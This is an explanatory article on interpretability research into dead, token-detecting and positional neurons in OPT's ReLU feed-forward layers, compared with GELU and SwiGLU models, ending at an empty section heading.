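# Dead, N-gram-Detecting and Positional Neurons in ReLU Language Models and in GELU and SwiGLU Models

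## Background: neurons, activation functions and what it means to be silent

Large language models such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer (also called the MLP or FFN) processes each token separately. A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the token's current state and passes it through a fixed function, called the activation function.

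ReLU was the standard activation function for a long time. It returns zero for every negative input, so a ReLU neuron is either on or completely off. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and recorded only whether each neuron's output was zero. They found three unusual kinds of neuron. Dead neurons output zero on every token of a large, varied test corpus. N-gram detectors fire for a specific short sequence of tokens ending at the current one. The simplest kind, a token detector, fires if and only if the current token is one of a few given tokens. Positional neurons fire mainly according to a token's position in the text.

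Most later models use GELU or SwiGLU, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero, so "never fires" needs a new definition for them. Whether dead, n-gram-detecting and positional neurons persist in these models, become fewer or disappear depends largely on how close to zero the outputs get and how a tiny output affects a neuron during training.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

A transformer keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (in OPT, plus a vector for the token's position). Every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output to this vector, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

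A neuron reads this stream through a dot product. It multiplies the stream vector x, usually after a normalisation step, by its input weights w and adds a bias b if the model has one. The result is the pre-activation, z = w·x + b. The activation function f turns it into the activation, a = f(z), and the neuron adds a times its output vector v to the stream. For a layer with n neurons,

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

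The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, each with one output vector, for a total of about 37,000 vectors. These vectors are the same for every text, and only their multipliers change.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used this sum to interpret single neurons. A neuron's output vector v has the same length as the residual stream, so one can multiply it by the matrix that the model uses for its final prediction. That matrix holds one vector e for each token in the vocabulary, and the product e·v is the token's score. Adding a·v to the stream multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by exp(a × e·v), so a positive activation a raises it for tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative scores. Sorting the vocabulary by score puts the tokens that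 the neuron promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom. One GPT-2 neuron has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens.

Many neurons are harder to interpret than that. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for common themes among the 30 top tokens of sampled output vectors. In GPT-2, the students could assign about 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. The projection is therefore informative, but it leaves most of the tokens unexplained. It also captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers take the same update as input and may transform it, which matters most for neurons in early layers.

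ReLU activations are never negative, so a ReLU neuron that suppresses a token never promotes it. Under the functions below, the activation a can be negative, and the neuron then promotes the tokens it would otherwise suppress, and vice versa.

### Smooth curves and their negative tails

The three basic functions are:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
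- SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero. If a neuron keeps its input z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero, GELU is its average output. SiLU is also called Swish, though strictly Swish is a family of functions, z·σ(βz), that equals SiLU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows (*Searching for Activation Functions*, 2017).

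The table gives each function's output and its slope, meaning how fast the output changes as z changes.

| Pre-activation | ReLU output | ReLU slope | GELU output | GELU slope | SiLU output | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0 | −0.000000006 | −0.00000004 | −0.015 | −0.012 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.0040 | −0.012 | −0.142 | −0.088 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.083 | −0.269 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined (software uses 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
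| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.731 | 0.928 |

As z decreases from zero, both smooth functions become negative, reach a minimum and then rise back towards zero. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, near z = −0.75. SiLU's is about −0.28, near z = −1.28, and *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as a "soft floor".

GELU's negative tail shrinks at a Gaussian rate, roughly like e^(−z²/2), while SiLU's shrinks only exponentially. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) draws this contrast in a proof. SiLU's output is about 35 times as large as GELU's at z = −3 and about 2.5 million times as large at z = −6. A GELU neuron whose input is −6 on every token is effectively silent, while a SiLU neuron with the same input subtracts 1.5% of its output vector from the residual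 stream each time. One such contribution may be negligible, but a layer has thousands of neurons, so their contributions could add up.

*Searching for Activation Functions* reports that a large percentage of pre-activations in a trained Swish network are negative, falling between −5 and 0.

GELU can produce exact zeros through rounding. Programs often compute it as (z/2)(1 + erf(z/√2)), where erf is the error function, and in 32-bit arithmetic the second factor rounds to zero at z = −6. An approximation that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer, z·σ(1.702z), is instead too far from zero at the same point, giving about −0.0002. Counts based on exact zeros or a very small threshold therefore depend partly on how GELU is implemented.

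### Gated neurons

SwiGLU and GeGLU change the neuron itself as well as the curve. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested feed-forward layers in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, a gate reading g = w_gate·x and an input reading u = w_in·x. The activation is their product after the gate has passed through the curve:

- SwiGLU: a = SiLU(g) × u
- GeGLU: a = GELU(g) × u

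The neuron then adds a times its output vector to the stream, as before. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of the older design's two. They are usually called the gate, up and down projections, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). To keep the parameter count equal, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. Raw counts of dead or specialised neurons are therefore not directly comparable between gated and ungated models of the same size.

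Because u can be any number, a gated activation can be large and negative, which no ReLU or GELU activation can be. Two negative readings also make a positive activation. In a SwiGLU neuron, for example, g = −1 and u = −4 give about 1.08. A gated neuron can be silent because the gate reading is far into the negative tail or because the input reading is close to zero, but neither reading alone determines whether it is silent. A SwiGLU neuron with a gate reading of −6 and an input reading of 10 still has an activation of about −0.15, which is close to the most negative value a plain GELU neuron can produce.

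Shazeer's results suggest that the gate improved performance more than the smooth curve did. In the full-length training runs, plain ReLU reached a held-out loss of 1.677, GELU 1.679 and Swish 1.683, where lower is better. Adding a gate to ReLU reduced the loss to 1.645, and GeGLU and SwiGLU reached 1.633 and 1.636. These were single runs, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between gated and ungated layers is larger than the run-to-run variation Shazeer measured in shorter training. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain. OPT and a SwiGLU model differ in both the curve and the gate, as well as in data and training, so differences in their dead, n-gram-detecting or positional neurons are hard to attribute to any one of these.

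### How ReLU neurons die

Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, define the "dying ReLU" as the problem of neurons that become inactive and output zero for any input. The mechanism follows from the way training works. After each batch of text, an optimiser adjusts every weight using the gradient of the loss, a measure of how much the prediction error would change if that weight changed. For one token, the gradient for a neuron's input weights is a product of three factors:

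(effect of the activation on the loss) × f′(z) × x,

where f′(z) is the slope of the activation function. For a ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation the slope is zero, so the whole product is zero. The output vector learns nothing either, because its gradient is proportional to the activation, which is also zero. If the neuron is silent on every training token, all the terms vanish and the loss cannot move any of its weights.

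*Synaptic Stripping* (2023) gives a simple example of a dead neuron, one whose inputs are all positive and whose weights have all become negative. It also notes that adaptive optimisers, which speed up training, can cause large jumps that push neurons into this state.

A neuron that is dead in this sense cannot recover through its own gradient, but it is not always dead for good. Earlier layers keep learning, and a shift in the vectors they produce may lift the neuron's pre-activation above zero again. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, also acts without any gradient from the loss. A test corpus cannot prove that a neuron is dead in this sense. As Voita and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron that never fires on their data might respond to a pattern too rare to appear in it.

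For large negative inputs, smooth functions such as SiLU and GELU don't multiply the gradient by exactly zero, as ReLU does. At z = −6, SiLU reduces the gradient to about 1/80 of what it would be with a slope of 1, which still leaves some gradient to learn from. GELU reduces it by a factor of nearly 30 million, and *IGLU* (2026), which proposes a heavier-tailed alternative, describes GELU's gradients for large negative inputs as negligible.

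Small gradients can still produce substantial updates, because AdamW, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. But AdamW also adds a small constant to the divisor, often 10⁻⁸, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) point out in *Training nGPT* that this constant suppresses updates once the gradient estimate is comparable to it or smaller. A GELU neuron whose input is −6 on all tokens would probably fall in that range, so its difference from a ReLU neuron may matter little in practice.

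A nonzero gradient may also push a neuron deeper into its negative tail, so smoothness makes recovery possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose that on some token a SiLU neuron has z = −3 and a higher activation would reduce the loss. To the left of its minimum, SiLU falls as z rises, so gradient descent on that token makes z more negative, which raises the output from −0.14 towards zero.

In a gated neuron, the gradient for the gate weights is proportional to f′(g) × u, where u is the input reading, and the gradient for the input weights is proportional to f(g). When g is far into the negative tail of f, both gradients are small, and so is the gradient for the output vector. A value of u near zero is less damaging, because it shrinks the gradients for the gate weights and the output vector but not the one for the input weights.

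### Which models use which function

GPT-2 uses GELU, and so does Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI trained for studying how language models develop. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), the Llama, OLMo, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi models it examines use SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma uses GeGLU. The dense Qwen3 models still use SwiGLU. Google's earlier PaLM also used it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

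Some new models still produce exact zeros. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model with about 32 billion parameters, specifies squared ReLU, max(0, z)². This function's output and slope are both zero for every negative pre-activation z, so neurons can die just as they do with ReLU. For positive z the slope is 2z, which is tiny just above zero, so a neuron close to going silent already learns slowly.

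Nemotron 3 Nano is also a mixture-of-experts model. It splits its feed-forward layers into many small ones, called experts, and sends each token through 6 of 128 experts, plus 2 that every token uses. A neuron in an unselected expert contributes nothing, whatever its activation function, so a count of silent neurons in such a model has to separate those silenced by routing from those silenced by ReLU.

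*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA carried the design forward, starting Lightning from the Nano 3 weights and keeping that model's settings except for added prediction layers. NVIDIA may eventually replace squared ReLU, however. Loshchilov and Ginsburg, who work at NVIDIA, compared it with SwiGLU in a normalised variant of the Nemotron 3 architecture at six sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU reached a lower loss at every size, by about 1% of the training loss at the largest, but ran up to 5% slower. They suggest adopting SwiGLU as the baseline for that variant.

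## Activation counts in OPT: dead neurons and token detectors

Voita and colleagues deliberately chose a method that needs little compute. They recorded only whether each activation was zero, which requires no training or gradients. They also loaded one layer at a time, so a single GPU was enough even for the 66-billion-parameter model.

OPT suits this kind of counting because Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022, *OPT*) trained every size on the same corpus of about 180 billion tokens. This makes the sizes easier to compare with each other than with models from another laboratory. Some settings still change with size, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

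Most of the counts use a little over 5 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit and code. For dead neurons, Voita and colleagues used over 20 million tokens, adding European Parliament proceedings, court opinions, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange posts.

### How silent the dead neurons are

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. Each of its 64 layers has 36,864 neurons, four times the length of the residual stream, so 70% of a layer is about 25,800 neurons. The dead neurons are in the first half of the network, and almost every neuron in the second half fires at some point. Larger models have a higher proportion of dead neurons, and their other neurons fire less often. Within a model, the neurons that do fire are least active in the layers with the most dead neurons.

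If a neuron never fires on a test corpus, we can estimate an upper limit on its firing rate. Suppose it fires with probability p on each token, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it never fires on N tokens is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). For N = 20 million, this drops to 5% when p is about 1.5 in 10 million, so we can rule out higher firing rates with 95% confidence.

That is a low rate, but OPT's training corpus is about 9,000 times as large as this test corpus. A neuron firing 1.5 times per 10 million tokens would fire about 27,000 times in one pass through the training data, and each firing could contribute to updating its weights.

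Because so many neurons are silent, the limit is stricter for most of them. If every neuron in a layer fired on 1.5 in 10 million tokens, only 5% would stay silent. For 70% to stay silent at a common rate, that rate would have to be about 1.8 in 100 million, which would still mean about 3,200 firings in the training corpus.

Real tokens are not independent, however, because unusual words and formats cluster in a few documents, and this loosens the limit again. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the test corpus would contain only 20,000 of them, and a neuron that responds to one kind of document could fire in 1.5 of every 10,000 documents and still go unnoticed. OPT's training data also include books, news stories, film subtitles and patents, none of which are among the test sources that Voita and colleagues name. A neuron that responds only to the layout of subtitles might therefore look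 dead in their counts.

### Token detectors and the 95% test

Many of the neurons that do fire in the first half of the network respond to very few tokens. To find the token detectors among them, Voita and colleagues used a test with three steps:

1. Select neurons for which between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of all firings.
2. From those tokens, keep only the ones on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time they occur.
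3. Accept the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its firings.

The second step is needed because a neuron that fires almost only on certain tokens may not fire every time they appear. Suppose 98% of a neuron's firings are on the token "title", but it fires on only 60% of that token's occurrences. Its firing probably depends on context, such as whether the text is about sport or books. This neuron passes the first step but fails the second, which removes its only token. The analysis leaves out the marker that begins each text, because that token accounts for most of the firings of many neurons.

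The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Most respond to variants of one word that differ in capitalisation, ending or a leading space. The published description of the test gives no minimum number of firings, so the count may include neurons that fired only once, on a token that occurred only once. The test also counts a barely positive activation the same as a large one.

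Smaller models have fewer detectors, and the number per layer first rises and then falls with depth. In models with 13 billion or more parameters, detectors are already common in the first layer.

No layer of the 66B model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together cover over 10,000, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary, because each layer mostly detects tokens that no earlier layer detects. Voita and colleagues compare the layers to an ensemble whose members divide the work, though one might have expected each layer to refine the previous layer's results. The counts fit this comparison but don't explain how the division arises. Perhaps once an early layer handles a token well, a second detector for it would reduce the loss very little, so training would be unlikely to produce one.

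The same approach extends to trigrams, which are sequences of three tokens. The paper allows up to 50 different trigrams per neuron and keeps both 95% thresholds. Larger models again have more of these detectors, and each layer again covers mostly new trigrams. The number of covered trigrams jumps at 30 billion parameters, much more abruptly than for single tokens. For bigrams, which are sequences of two tokens, the paper reports only how many it takes to account for a neuron's firings, and this number is also smaller in larger models.

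The trigram counts are harder to interpret than the token counts. A token that occurs 30 times in the test corpus can end at most 30 different trigrams, so a neuron that detects only that token would also count as a trigram detector. The published description of the procedure includes no step to remove such cases. Detectors for rare single tokens could therefore account for an unknown part of the jump at 30 billion parameters.

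### Detectors that suppress their own trigger

One detector that Voita and colleagues show, neuron 34,220 in layer 5 of the 66B model, fires for four tokens: "weather" and "Weather", each with and without a leading space. To see what the neuron does when it fires, they projected its output vector onto the vocabulary, the method Geva and colleagues had used to find promoted tokens, and looked at both ends of the resulting list.

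| Tokens promoted | Score | Tokens suppressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| patterns | 0.11 | weather (with leading space) | −0.07 |
| conditions | 0.10 | Weather (with leading space) | −0.07 |
| pattern | 0.10 | Weather | −0.07 |
| condition | 0.08 | bart | −0.08 |
| proof | 0.07 | antry | −0.08 |

The promoted tokens are plausible continuations, as in "weather patterns", "weather conditions" and "weatherproof". Three of the five most suppressed tokens are the ones that make the neuron fire. Such lists contain noise, and the other two tokens, "bart" and "antry", are word fragments with no obvious connection to the weather.

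A single neuron has a modest effect. These scores mean that, at an activation of 1, the neuron directly multiplies the unnormalised probability of "patterns" by e^0.11, or about 1.12, and that of "weather" by e^−0.07, or about 0.93. A larger activation would have a larger effect.

Over 80% of the token detectors have output vectors that point away from their triggers, compared with the roughly half expected if the two were unrelated. The triggers are not always as close to the bottom of the list as they are here.

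Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes information about the current token. Earlier work had mostly assumed that later additions to the residual stream only obscure that token's embedding. Subtracting part of the embedding with a detector would be a more direct mechanism, and they believe they have found the first known example of it.

A more ordinary description of the same weights is that they lower the probability of an immediate repetition, which improves prediction because text rarely contains "weather weather". OPT uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score predictions, so making a token less likely as the next word is nearly the same operation as subtracting its embedding from the stream. The projection cannot distinguish between the two descriptions or show how much later layers depend on the subtraction. Testing that dependence would require switching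 the detectors off and checking whether later layers still carry the token's identity.

### Spare neurons or neurons that died in training

Voita and colleagues explain both the dead neurons and the token detectors by comparing the number of features in a layer with the number of neurons. Early layers deal mainly with a limited number of shallow features, such as individual words. A wide layer can give many of these features their own neuron and may still have neurons left over. Later layers deal with meaning and reasoning, where the possible features far outnumber the neurons, so each feature has to be spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features.

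This account fits the observations that dead neurons and token detectors occur in the same half of the network and that both become more common as models get wider. The paper also argues that the account would gain support if the silent neurons turned out to respond to very rare patterns, because such neurons would be dedicated to single features. But this makes the account hard to refute with activation counts, since it is consistent with both neurons that never fire and neurons that almost never do.

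A single layer with 70% dead neurons has almost five times as many dead neurons as the whole model has token detectors, yet about four fifths of the vocabulary has no detector. It is not obvious why training leaves so many early-layer neurons idle instead of using them to detect more tokens. Perhaps detectors for the remaining tokens would help little, or perhaps the idle neurons stopped firing during training and could no longer be put to use.

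Following neurons through training can separate these explanations, which counts on finished models cannot do. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer ReLU language model with 32,768 neurons per layer and recorded which neurons fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. In the first layer, 97% of the neurons fired in the first batch of training, but only 13% did at the end. In the last layer, the share rose from 88% to 96%. So most of the first layer's silent neurons started out active, and something in training turned them off. About 5% of a layer's neurons were silent from the start and stayed that way.

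Wild and Anderson then tested whether the silent neurons still mattered. At step 50,000 of a million-step run, about 30% of all neurons were silent in a batch. They forced these neurons to zero for the rest of training and found no statistical difference in accuracy. Performance collapsed when they instead zeroed the same share of neurons at random.

In a second experiment, Wild and Anderson trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the same layer had ended up using in an earlier run. A similar share fell silent again. The first layer had used 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons (23%), and the new first layer used 1,364 of its 7,455 (18%). This counts against the explanation that the earlier model simply had more neurons than it needed, because the smaller layers should then have used nearly all of theirs. The smaller model also performed substantially worse.

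Removing silent neurons at step 50,000 does not harm the model, although leaving out the same number from the start harms it a lot. Wild and Anderson suggest that this is because only a certain fraction of randomly initialised neurons is suitable for what a layer tends to learn. A wide layer would then help by offering more candidates, even though most of them drop out. They did not test this idea further.

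Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) propose in *Maxwell's Demon at Work* that neurons die because of noise in training. Each training step is noisy because it uses only a small sample of the data, and this noise sometimes moves an active neuron's weights into a region where the neuron never fires. The neuron then gets no gradient, and therefore no noise that could move it back. In small networks trained on images of digits, far fewer neurons died when the researchers replaced the usual noise with random noise that also reached silent neurons. In a larger image classifier, dead neurons accumulated suddenly early in training and few recovered. Higher learning rates and stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, both increased the number of dead neurons.

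These results come from image models, so they support the mechanism but not any particular number for OPT. The evidence from language models is mixed. In Wild and Anderson's experiments, raising the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 cut the share of first-layer neurons in use from 37% to 13%, which is consistent with the mechanism, but at 0.005 the share was higher again, at 20%.

Wild and Anderson doubt that accidents explain the dead neurons, partly because few neurons died in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest. This argument is weaker if the learning rate followed a cosine decay over the full million steps, because it would still have been above 99% of its peak at step 50,000, by which time the first layer had already collapsed. Still, the delay suggests that a high learning rate alone is not enough and that something the model learns in the meantime also matters.

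OPT's training settings don't show which explanation is right either. According to Zhang and colleagues, the peak learning rate falls from 0.0006 in the 125M model to 0.00008 in the 66B model, and the batch size quadruples. Both changes should reduce accidental deaths, yet the largest models have the most dead neurons. But a neuron in the 66B model also has 12 times as many input weights. The AdamW optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so a single step could shift the neuron's pre-activation by up to 1.6 times as much as in the smallest model, which could make accidental deaths more likely.

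Training may also push activations down for reasons unrelated to language. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) found that about half the neurons in a ReLU transformer are active on a given token before training, but only 2.7% on average afterwards. They proved that at the start of training, under common ways of setting the initial weights, the gradient on average lowers every positive activation. They also trained image transformers on random labels, and in every layer fewer than 10% of neurons were active. Neurons can therefore fire rarely even when there are no meaningful features to assign to them. This weakens one part of the argument from OPT, though firing rarely is not the same as never firing, and random labels could not produce detectors for "weather".

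*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, by Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), provides the most direct test of whether dead neurons can be revived. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter gated models with ReLU on the gate and a penalty on large activations. Over 30% of the neurons were dead after about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps. In another run, they moved the gate weights of dead neurons a tenth of the way towards new random values after every step. This almost eliminated dead neurons, but the final loss barely changed, from 2.297 to 2.298, and average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 46.2% to 46.6%.

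The neurons had therefore died for avoidable reasons, and the model lost little as a result. OPT was trained without such a penalty, so its neurons may have died for other reasons. Still, the result shows that the two explanations are compatible, since training can switch off neurons that the model may have little use for anyway. On the present evidence, this combination is more plausible for OPT than early layers simply having more neurons than words to detect.

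### OPT-350M and the limits of the counts

OPT-350M is the only exception among the OPT models. It has no dead neurons, and it lacks the early neurons found in the other sizes that respond to only a few tokens or short sequences. It does have positional neurons.

Voita and colleagues point to a difference in how OPT-350M normalises its vectors, that is, rescales them to a standard size. The other OPT models normalise the input to each attention and feed-forward block and add the block's output to an unnormalised stream, which gives x + F(norm(x)), where F is the block. OPT-350M adds first and normalises the sum, which gives norm(x + F(x)). *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) notes the same exception in the published model.

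OPT-350M's other settings look unremarkable. It has 24 layers, as many as OPT-1.3B, and its width and learning rate lie between those of the 125M and 1.3B models. Like all the others, it uses ReLU and started training with every bias at zero. The order of normalisation is therefore the likeliest explanation, but it is unclear why it would have this effect. Neurons receive a normalised vector under either order, so the scale of their input is not an obvious explanation. Establishing the cause would require training the same model twice and changing only the order.

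Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in another ReLU model, Google's T5-Base, which has 3,072 neurons per layer, like OPT-125M. When they ran about 410,000 tokens through it, even the least active neuron in the first layer fired on about 0.001% of them, or roughly four times. The other layers looked similar. T5 normalises before each block, as most OPT models do, so ReLU and this order of normalisation are not enough together to produce dead neurons.

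The four language-model studies checked very different amounts of text. For each study, the third column of the table gives the highest firing rate that a silent neuron could still have, based on the earlier calculation at 95% confidence and assuming independent tokens.

| Study | Tokens checked | Possible firings per million tokens | Silent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues, OPT-66B | over 20 million | 0.15 | over 70% in some layers |
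| Cetin and colleagues, with activation penalty | about 1 million | 2.9 | over 30% on average |
| Li and colleagues, T5-Base | about 410,000 | 7.3 | none |
| Wild and Anderson, first layer | 8,192 | 366 | 87% |

The T5 result is strong despite the smaller corpus, because a neuron that fires at least once in 410,000 tokens would also fire on any larger corpus that includes them. Wild and Anderson's figure is much weaker evidence. A detector for a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would be silent in 44% of their batches, so some of their silent neurons may be working detectors. Their masking experiment might not reveal this, because losing a few such detectors might not measurably change overall accuracy.

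ReLU can produce dead neurons, but OPT-350M and T5-Base show that it does not always do so. So if a GELU or SwiGLU model has no dead neurons, its activation function may not be the reason. A comparison with ReLU models would also have to account for normalisation, width and training settings.

The published version of the OPT study includes a limitations section that the preprint lacks. Voita and colleagues say there that their results may not hold for other architectures and activation functions, that they studied only neurons in feed-forward layers, and that models with more than 66 billion parameters may behave differently. They add that later work on GPT-2, which uses GELU, confirmed their findings on positional neurons and concept suppression, but they mention no such confirmation for dead neurons.

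## Activation counts in OPT: neurons that track position

While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about, so they searched for neurons whose firing depends on position in any way. They ran full-length texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code through the OPT models and recorded the positions at which each neuron fired.

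### The mutual-information test

The search relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two quantities are a token's position and whether the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on a share f of all tokens and on a share f_p of the tokens at position p. Its score is

I = (1/T) × Σ [ f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ],

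where the sum runs over all T = 2,048 positions and 0 · log 0 counts as zero.

The expression in square brackets compares how often the neuron fires at position p with how often it fires on average. The first term covers the texts in which the neuron fires at p. Its logarithm is positive if the neuron fires more often there than average and negative if it fires less often, and f_p weights the logarithm by how often the neuron fires at p. The second term does the same for the texts in which the neuron does not fire there. One of the terms can be negative, but their sum is never negative and equals zero only when f_p = f. Dividing by T averages the result over all positions. Voita and colleagues call a neuron positional if its score is above 0.05.

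The score depends on the base of the logarithm, which neither the main text nor the derivation in the appendix specifies. Three hypothetical neurons illustrate the effect of the cut-off under the two usual bases.

| When the neuron fires | Score, natural log | Score, base 2 | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the first half, never in the second | 0.693 | 1.000 | yes |
| 40% of the time in one half, 60% in the other | 0.020 | 0.029 | no |
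| Always at the first ten positions, never later | 0.031 | 0.045 | no |

The first neuron fires on half of all tokens, so f = 0.5. In the first half of the text, f_p = 1 and the bracket is ln(1/0.5) = 0.693. In the second half, the silence term is also 0.693. A score of 0.693 is the highest any neuron can have.

The second neuron also has f = 0.5. In the half of positions where it fires 60% of the time, the bracket is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020, and the other half gives the same value. The test correctly rejects this neuron, because position only weakly predicts whether it fires.

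The third neuron is different because position completely determines whether it fires. It fires only at the first 10 of 2,048 positions, so f is about 0.005. The bracket is ln(2,048/10) = 5.32 at those ten positions and 0.005 at each of the other 2,038, which gives an average of 0.031. The average is low because a neuron's score can't exceed the uncertainty about whether it fires, and there is little uncertainty about a neuron that almost never fires.

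The test can therefore miss neurons that fire only at the very start of a text. Such a neuron would have to fire at no fewer than the first 18 positions to pass with natural logarithms, or the first 12 with base 2. The neurons that prompted the search may not pass. Lowering the cut-off would not solve the problem, because a neuron that fires at exactly the first five positions scores 0.017, and any cut-off low enough to include it would also include the 40/60 neuron, which scores higher.

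An older measure avoids this. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) computed the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that position explains. For the three neurons in the table, treated as either on or off, that share is 100%, 4% and 100%. The measure also works on the activation values themselves, so unlike mutual information as Voita and colleagues use it, it can be applied to a GELU or SwiGLU neuron without first deciding when that neuron counts as off.

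### Why the first few positions matter

The gap may matter, because several studies suggest that models process the start of a text differently from the rest. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, averaged each layer's output at each position over about 32,000 texts. Averaging removes most of the content and leaves a vector that reflects position. In variants of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct vectors after the first layer. Later positions acquired distinct vectors over the following layers.

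Dong and colleagues then removed the position vectors of the first four tokens from the attention computation. In a variant without any position encoding, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 7.6 to over 1,000. Removing the vectors of tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 13.4. The model appears to use the first few tokens as a reference point for all later positions.

This experiment concerns whole vectors, not individual neurons. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in nearly all the language models it tested, the first position produces extremely large values in the middle layers, whatever token is there, and that feed-forward blocks amplify them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds the strongest effect in one layer. If a neuron in that layer fires only at the first position, it scores about 0.004, which is far too low for the test to detect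 it.

### Four firing patterns

Voita and colleagues sort the neurons that pass the test by plotting how often each one fires at each position:

- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly along the text. In the clearest cases, a neuron always fires inside certain ranges of positions and never outside them.
- Neurons with both extremes have a range where they always fire and a range where they never do, without oscillating. Most of them fire only before, or only after, some position.
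- Neurons with one extreme have a range where they always fire or a range where they never do, but not both. Elsewhere their firing also depends on the text.
- The remaining neurons depend strongly on position but never settle at 0% or 100%. They usually have the lowest scores of the four types.

Each type has a strong and a weak form. For the first three, the pattern is strong if the firing rate is exactly 0% or 100% in the relevant ranges and weak if it is only close to those values.

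A high score alone would not prove that a neuron responds to position. Code files often begin with import statements, for example, so a neuron that detects these would fire mostly near the start. The strong cases are convincing because their patterns look the same in encyclopaedia articles, mathematics problems and code, which have little in common at any given position. Position 1 is an exception because OPT places the same marker at the start of every text. If a neuron fires only there, its firing counts can't be used to distinguish a positional neuron from a token detector for the marker.

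The most striking example is in the second layer of the 125M model, where ten of the 3,072 neurons are strongly oscillatory. Their ranges have similar shapes but are shifted relative to one another, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. Voita and colleagues find that none of the ten is redundant.

One oscillatory neuron fires in several separate ranges of positions, so its firing alone leaves the token's position ambiguous. Combining ten of them narrows down the position, and neurons that switch only once can show which part of the text the token is in. Voita and colleagues infer that small models can work out absolute position rather accurately. The firing patterns contain that information, but nobody switched off the ten neurons to see whether later layers use it.

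### Fewer precise patterns in larger models

Oscillatory neurons are the most common type of positional neuron in the models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons with both extremes also disappear, and those with one extreme become more common. All of these models have a learned vector for each position, so the larger ones have the same positional information. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position.

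The counts fit that reading, but a larger model also has many more neurons per layer and could spread information about position over hundreds of them, each scoring below 0.05. The test would miss these neurons because it examines them one at a time. Training a classifier to predict position from a whole layer, at each model size, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The number of positional neurons rises and falls once in roughly the first third of the network and again in the rest, where the positional patterns are weaker. Dead neurons and n-gram detectors are also common in the first third, so Voita and colleagues suggest that the model first uses position to recognise short local patterns and later to handle longer contexts. They did not test this. The weaker patterns in later layers agree with *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), which found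 that language models gradually lose information about a token's position in higher layers.

### Training with and without position vectors

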